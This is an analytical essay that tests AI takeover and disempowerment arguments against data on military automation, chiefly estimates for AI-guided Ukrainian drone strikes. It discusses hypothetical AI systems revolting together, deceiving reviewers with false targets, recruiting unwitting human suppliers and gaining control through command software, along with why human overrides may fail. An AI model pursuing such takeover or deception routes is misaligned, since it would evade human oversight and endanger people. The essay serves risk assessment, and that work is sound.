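The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by keeping whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends will also perform well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Christiano expects such systems to behave until people could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems stop working as intended at about the same time. He thinks this would probably happen during a war, a natural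 disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave, the disruption would push others beyond the conditions of their training, and more would fail. It could also happen without a fight. Leaders of an automated army might give an order that no system carries out, and then find that their emergency response fails in the same way.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, objected that readers would miss the military side of this scenario. He wrote that "all armies worth anything" would be robotic by that stage, which implies that nearly all the military force that matters would be automated. Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant. But he expected the failure to come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for things to go wrong than losing a "clean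 war". His version therefore requires less automation, but he does not say how much.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) starts from the number of AI systems instead. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could run several hundred million copies of it for a year on the same computers. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and design weapons. Karnofsky expected AI to be operating many drones and aircraft by then, but wrote that a revolt did not strictly need this. In his version, machines could take control of weapons after the revolt had begun.

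Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control without any revolt. Governments depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an overthrow. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. Automation would weaken this check, even if every machine did what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues mention "increasingly capable autonomous military units" but do not estimate their number or their share of any force.

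*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people using AI to seize power. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI systems loyal to a small group could replace. A coup has to succeed in only one country, so it would take far less force than defeating every army in the world.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model from the First World War, shows why a single threshold would be hard to defend in any case. If every weapon on each side can fire at the other side, the difference between the squares of the two forces' sizes stays constant as they destroy each other. Two equal forces of 100 wipe each other out. If ten weapons on one side stop obeying and do nothing, the other side wins with about 44 left, since 100² − 90² = 1,900 and the square root of 1,900 is about 44. If the ten change sides, the side they join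 wins with about 63 left. But an army that started with twice as many weapons as its enemy could lose the same ten and still win easily. The model leaves out the trenches, mines and supply problems of real wars, but a small share of disobedient machines could still decide an even fight and make no difference to an uneven one.

For AI systems to win by disobeying together, five conditions would have to hold:

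- Machines control much of the force that armies can actually use.
- The AI in control can form a plan and follow it.
- The systems share a model, a maker or an update channel, so they could fail together.
- People cannot quickly override them.
- They can keep operating without people to supply them.

The gradual version of the argument assumes only that machines do work that people could once have refused to do. It does not require a plan or a simultaneous failure.

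### One hundred strikes in Ukraine

Of these conditions, outsiders can roughly quantify only machine control of force. The table starts from 100 successful strikes by Ukrainian forces in 2026, and each row is a subset of the one above it.

| Of 100 Ukrainian strikes | Likely number | Widest range | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone carries out the strike | 80–95 | 80–95 | What officials count as a strike |
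| Software steers the final approach | 3–17 | 1–32 | How many drones have guidance modules |
| Software chooses the target | 0–1 | 0–6 | Whether Hornet crews approve each target |
| An AI able to plan runs the attack | None known | No basis for a range | Secret uses |

The lower drone figure is the share of strike missions that CSIS gives for both armies, and the higher is the former Ukrainian defence minister's figure for September.

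The second row is based on the share of drones with AI guidance, most plausibly 2 to 10 per cent. If guidance doubles a drone's chance of hitting, and a fraction *g* of the fleet has it, guided drones account for 2*g*/(1 + *g*) of the hits. That gives 4 to 18 per cent of drone hits, or 3 to 17 of the 100 strikes. The widest range uses the low and high estimates of 0.8 and 20 per cent. If guidance made hits five times as likely, based on the midpoints of Bondar's interview figures, the top of that range would rise from 32 to 53 strikes. All these estimates apply only if crews switch the software on.

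The third row is based mainly on the Hornet. The upper limit of six in that row assumes that every middle-strike drone chose its own target and hit it. There is no evidence of even one case for the fourth row.

Using the 95 per cent figure as evidence that machines control the fighting would therefore overstate their control by a factor of about 100. Most of the drop is between the first two rows, because people still fly most drones all the way to the target.

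Russian strikes are harder to estimate because there is no reliable count of AI Molniyas or V2Us. Russia has gone further than Ukraine in removing the operator from ordinary attack drones, but its figure in the third row could be higher or lower than Ukraine's.

In the American campaign against Iran, by contrast, a language model reportedly helped to process targets, while people flew the aircraft and fired the missiles. The American number in the fourth row might be large if it included every strike that such a model had helped to prepare. But helping to prepare a target is a much smaller role than running the attack, and a commander had to approve each strike.

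### Nuclear weapons, aircraft, warships and infantry

Small drones dominate the front in Ukraine but carry very little of the world's destructive power. Ukraine reported 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025. If each delivered 3 kilograms of explosive, the total was about 2,500 tonnes, a sixth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Nine countries together have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, most of them much more powerful than that bomb.

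Nuclear forces have automated warning and communications far more than the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A fault in the warning software could still cause a catastrophe by leading the people in control to believe that an attack was under way, but it would not give AI systems a force of their own.

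Crewed aircraft delivered much of the heavy bombing in Gaza and Iran. Their autopilots can fly most of a mission, and a bad software update could ground a whole fleet. However, AI systems that could ground these aircraft through their software would not necessarily be able to fight with them. AI systems could weaken an army by disabling its equipment, but to replace the army they would have to make that equipment work for them.

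Warships carry some of the most automated weapons in service, such as the Phalanx, but a modern destroyer still needs a crew of about 300 to sail, repair and supply it. Uncrewed boats need fewer people, but the American military's largest announced delivery to the Middle East included only slightly more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles.

Infantry is the least automated part of present forces. More than 20 million people serve full time in the world's armed forces, and many of their jobs involve guarding a place, searching a building or deciding who may pass a checkpoint. A revolt by AI systems would need something like infantry to keep people out of the power stations and data centres the systems depend on. Some Ukrainian positions now have very few soldiers and rely on robots and drones instead, but people drive the robots and fly most of the drones.

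There is no sensible figure for the automated share of the world's military force as a whole, because it is hard to say how many drones should count as much as one submarine. The share made up of weapons that choose their own targets would depend heavily on the weight given to ship defences. The weighting matters less for the share controlled by an AI that can plan, because there is no public evidence that such an AI controls weapons in any of these categories.

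### Whether the AI in control could plan a revolt

To plan a revolt, an AI system would need some model of the world, including how people would respond. Christiano assumes that future systems will have "a detailed understanding of the world" and adapt their behaviour to achieve their goals. The recognition software on a Hornet or an AI Molniya can mark the wrong truck, but it has no such understanding and so cannot wait for a good moment to change sides.

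Bondar and Mande of CSIS describe a much more capable drone that would receive a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. They write that no one has fielded such "end-to-end" autonomy. Even Russia's V2U, which they call fully autonomous, apparently picks its own target but does not plan the mission.

Language models are much closer to meeting this condition. They can compare plans and use other software, but armies have mostly limited them to reading data and proposing options. The remaining barrier is partly a matter of permissions. If an officer let an agent send orders as well as draft them, that barrier would be gone for every unit that followed the orders. Changing an agent's permissions could take minutes, while building a large fleet of autonomous drones takes years. An AI able to plan might therefore gain control of forces through a headquarters long before it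 could run on a cheap drone.

Language models may not be able to carry out a long campaign reliably, because they still invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. These faults make a planned revolt less likely to succeed, but they also make a dangerous mistake more likely.

### Whether different systems would fail together

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS. The types differ greatly in number and many share parts, so one fault could affect more than the 0.25 per cent of the fleet that each type would make up if all were equally common. For example, the V2U and the AI Molniya both run the YOLOv5 detector, so a paint pattern that fooled one might well fool the other.

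Two drones that overlook the same striped truck fail together, but without a common purpose. The defection argument assumes that systems fail in a way that benefits them all, either because they coordinate or because each recognises an opportunity to revolt.

American command software is more divided than Ukraine's. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have an integration programme on top of Maven or alongside it, and manufacturers supply separate control programs for their drones. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Ukraine's Delta joins "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon called Operation Jailbreak to make its systems exchange data.

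CSIS considers this division a military weakness and recommends a common software layer. But the division is also a protection, because a faulty or hostile update to a common layer could reach every drone. CSIS wants the government to own the layer, which would guard against a company switching the system off but not against a flaw in the AI.

Buying models from several companies would reduce this risk only if the models had different flaws. Dung and Mai study the same problem in AI safety techniques. Every technique fails under some conditions, so developers combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail together. Companies train their language models on similar data with similar methods,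 so the Pentagon's use of several suppliers probably protects it better against one company's mistake than against a weakness that all such models share.

### How quickly people could take back control

Nobody can call back a drone without a radio link, but it does not stay in the air for long. An FPV drone's attack is over in minutes, and a jet-powered Geran uses up its range in about two hours. People can regain control of the fleet by launching no more drones. Those already in the air could still hit their targets, but stopping launches would limit what a disobedient fleet could do.

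Stopping command software would be technically easy too, since Ukrainian units could go back to radio calls and separate maps. But artillery would then take several times as long to respond to a report. An army might accept this delay during a quiet week but refuse it during an offensive, when the enemy's software was still working. That is also when Christiano expects a failure to be most dangerous.

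People also have to notice that something is wrong. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. A Military Times opinion article, *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), also warns against taking comfort from the phrase "human in the loop".

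Even a poor check would probably catch part of a large deception. A reviewer who spots only one false target in 20 has a 99 per cent chance of spotting at least one of 100. But one discovery might not make anyone suspect sabotage. Israeli officers accepted that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, so they would have had little reason to see one more wrong name as anything but a mistake. An army that expects its software to make mistakes needs some way to tell ordinary errors from a deception, such as comparing rejected targets across units.

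Overrides would be least useful if they ran through the systems that had stopped obeying. Leaders who cannot trust their command software need another way to reach their troops, and they need troops who can act without that software. Ukraine still has both, partly because jamming gives its soldiers constant practice working without a connection.

### How long machines could fight without people

Present forces are furthest from meeting this condition. People still charge, arm, launch and repair nearly every drone. AI is software inside larger systems of people and machines, as Military Times puts it, and cannot act in the real world without them.

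These workers therefore have some of the power that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to soldiers. A technician can stop an attack by refusing to fit a warhead, just as a pilot can by refusing to fly. If a fleet's technicians stopped work, the fleet would soon run out of drones ready to fly.

The dependence on human supply is less reassuring because people may not know whom they are helping. A soldier who receives a plausible order through the usual software has no reason to refuse it. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could also recruit people through threats, payments or genuine promises. The need for human supply therefore prevents an open revolt much better than a hidden one. Crews would presumably stop loading drones that started attacking their own side, but before that they might work for months for a system that was already pursuing its own goals.

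AI systems would also need electricity, replacement chips and working data centres. Robots already do some factory and warehouse work, and better ones could gradually take over loading and repairing weapons.

### Reasons the counts may understate the danger

Command software influences far more strikes than autonomous weapons do. CSIS argues that software coordinating drones is now "the warfighting system" and should no longer count as a supporting tool. Most Ukrainian drone strikes probably pass through the command software Delta, while software chooses the target in perhaps one in 100 or fewer. A hostile AI inside Delta could influence thousands of attacks by human pilots.

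Pilots would limit the damage from corrupt command software, since an FPV pilot usually sees the target on camera before hitting it. If Delta reported a Russian gun where there was actually a Ukrainian ambulance, the pilot would notice. No pilot sees the target of a missile sent to stored coordinates, which may be why nobody stopped the strike on the school in Iran. Corrupt command software would be most dangerous to an army that fights from a distance, even one with no autonomous weapons.

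The counts also cover only systems that armies have deliberately given to AI, while a sufficiently capable AI might break into others.

A low share can also rise quickly. AI-guided drones were about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's output in 2024 and are most plausibly 2 to 10 per cent in 2026. That is a 4- to 20-fold increase, equivalent to doubling every 6 to 12 months, though the real growth was probably slower because the 2024 figure is a minimum. There is no good evidence for a steady doubling, but if software now chose the target in 1 per cent of strikes and that share doubled every year, it would pass 50 per cent in less than six years.

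### Reasons they may overstate it

Armies may keep adopting AI slowly and piecemeal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations take much longer to change how they work than developers take to improve a model. Their essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it supports this objection only by analogy. Replicator fits the analogy well, because the Pentagon was slow to field even systems that companies could already make.

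In Ukraine, war removed much of the resistance that slows the adoption of military automation in peacetime, and drone output grew several hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to have a similar effect, because a country that insists on human soldiers and officials could fall behind one that does not. Governments may also prefer machines for political reasons, since obedient machines do not take bribes or join coups.

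Military competition does not always favour autonomy, however. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Fibre-optic drones are a small example of an interruption, because many Ukrainian units responded to jamming by connecting drones to human operators with a cable instead of using AI guidance.

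Rival armies are another obstacle to a common revolt. If Russia's or Ukraine's drones suddenly stopped fighting, the other side would notice and have every reason to take advantage. Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stayed under human control. That would be a disaster for much of humanity, but humans would still hold power in some places.

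Another commenter pointed out that the AI systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. The world would also struggle to recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is unlikely because they have no way to coordinate. In reply, someone cited China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away from the government without a joint plan. Once central authority was weak, each had a reason to act before the others. AI systems might behave the same way after the kind of shock Christiano describes, but only if many of them already commanded troops or weapons.

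Weapon counts are least informative about the gradual disempowerment version of the argument. An army could keep a person involved in every strike and still lose the check that Kulveit and colleagues care about, if that person never refused an order. The number of orders that people refuse would be more useful here than any weapon count.
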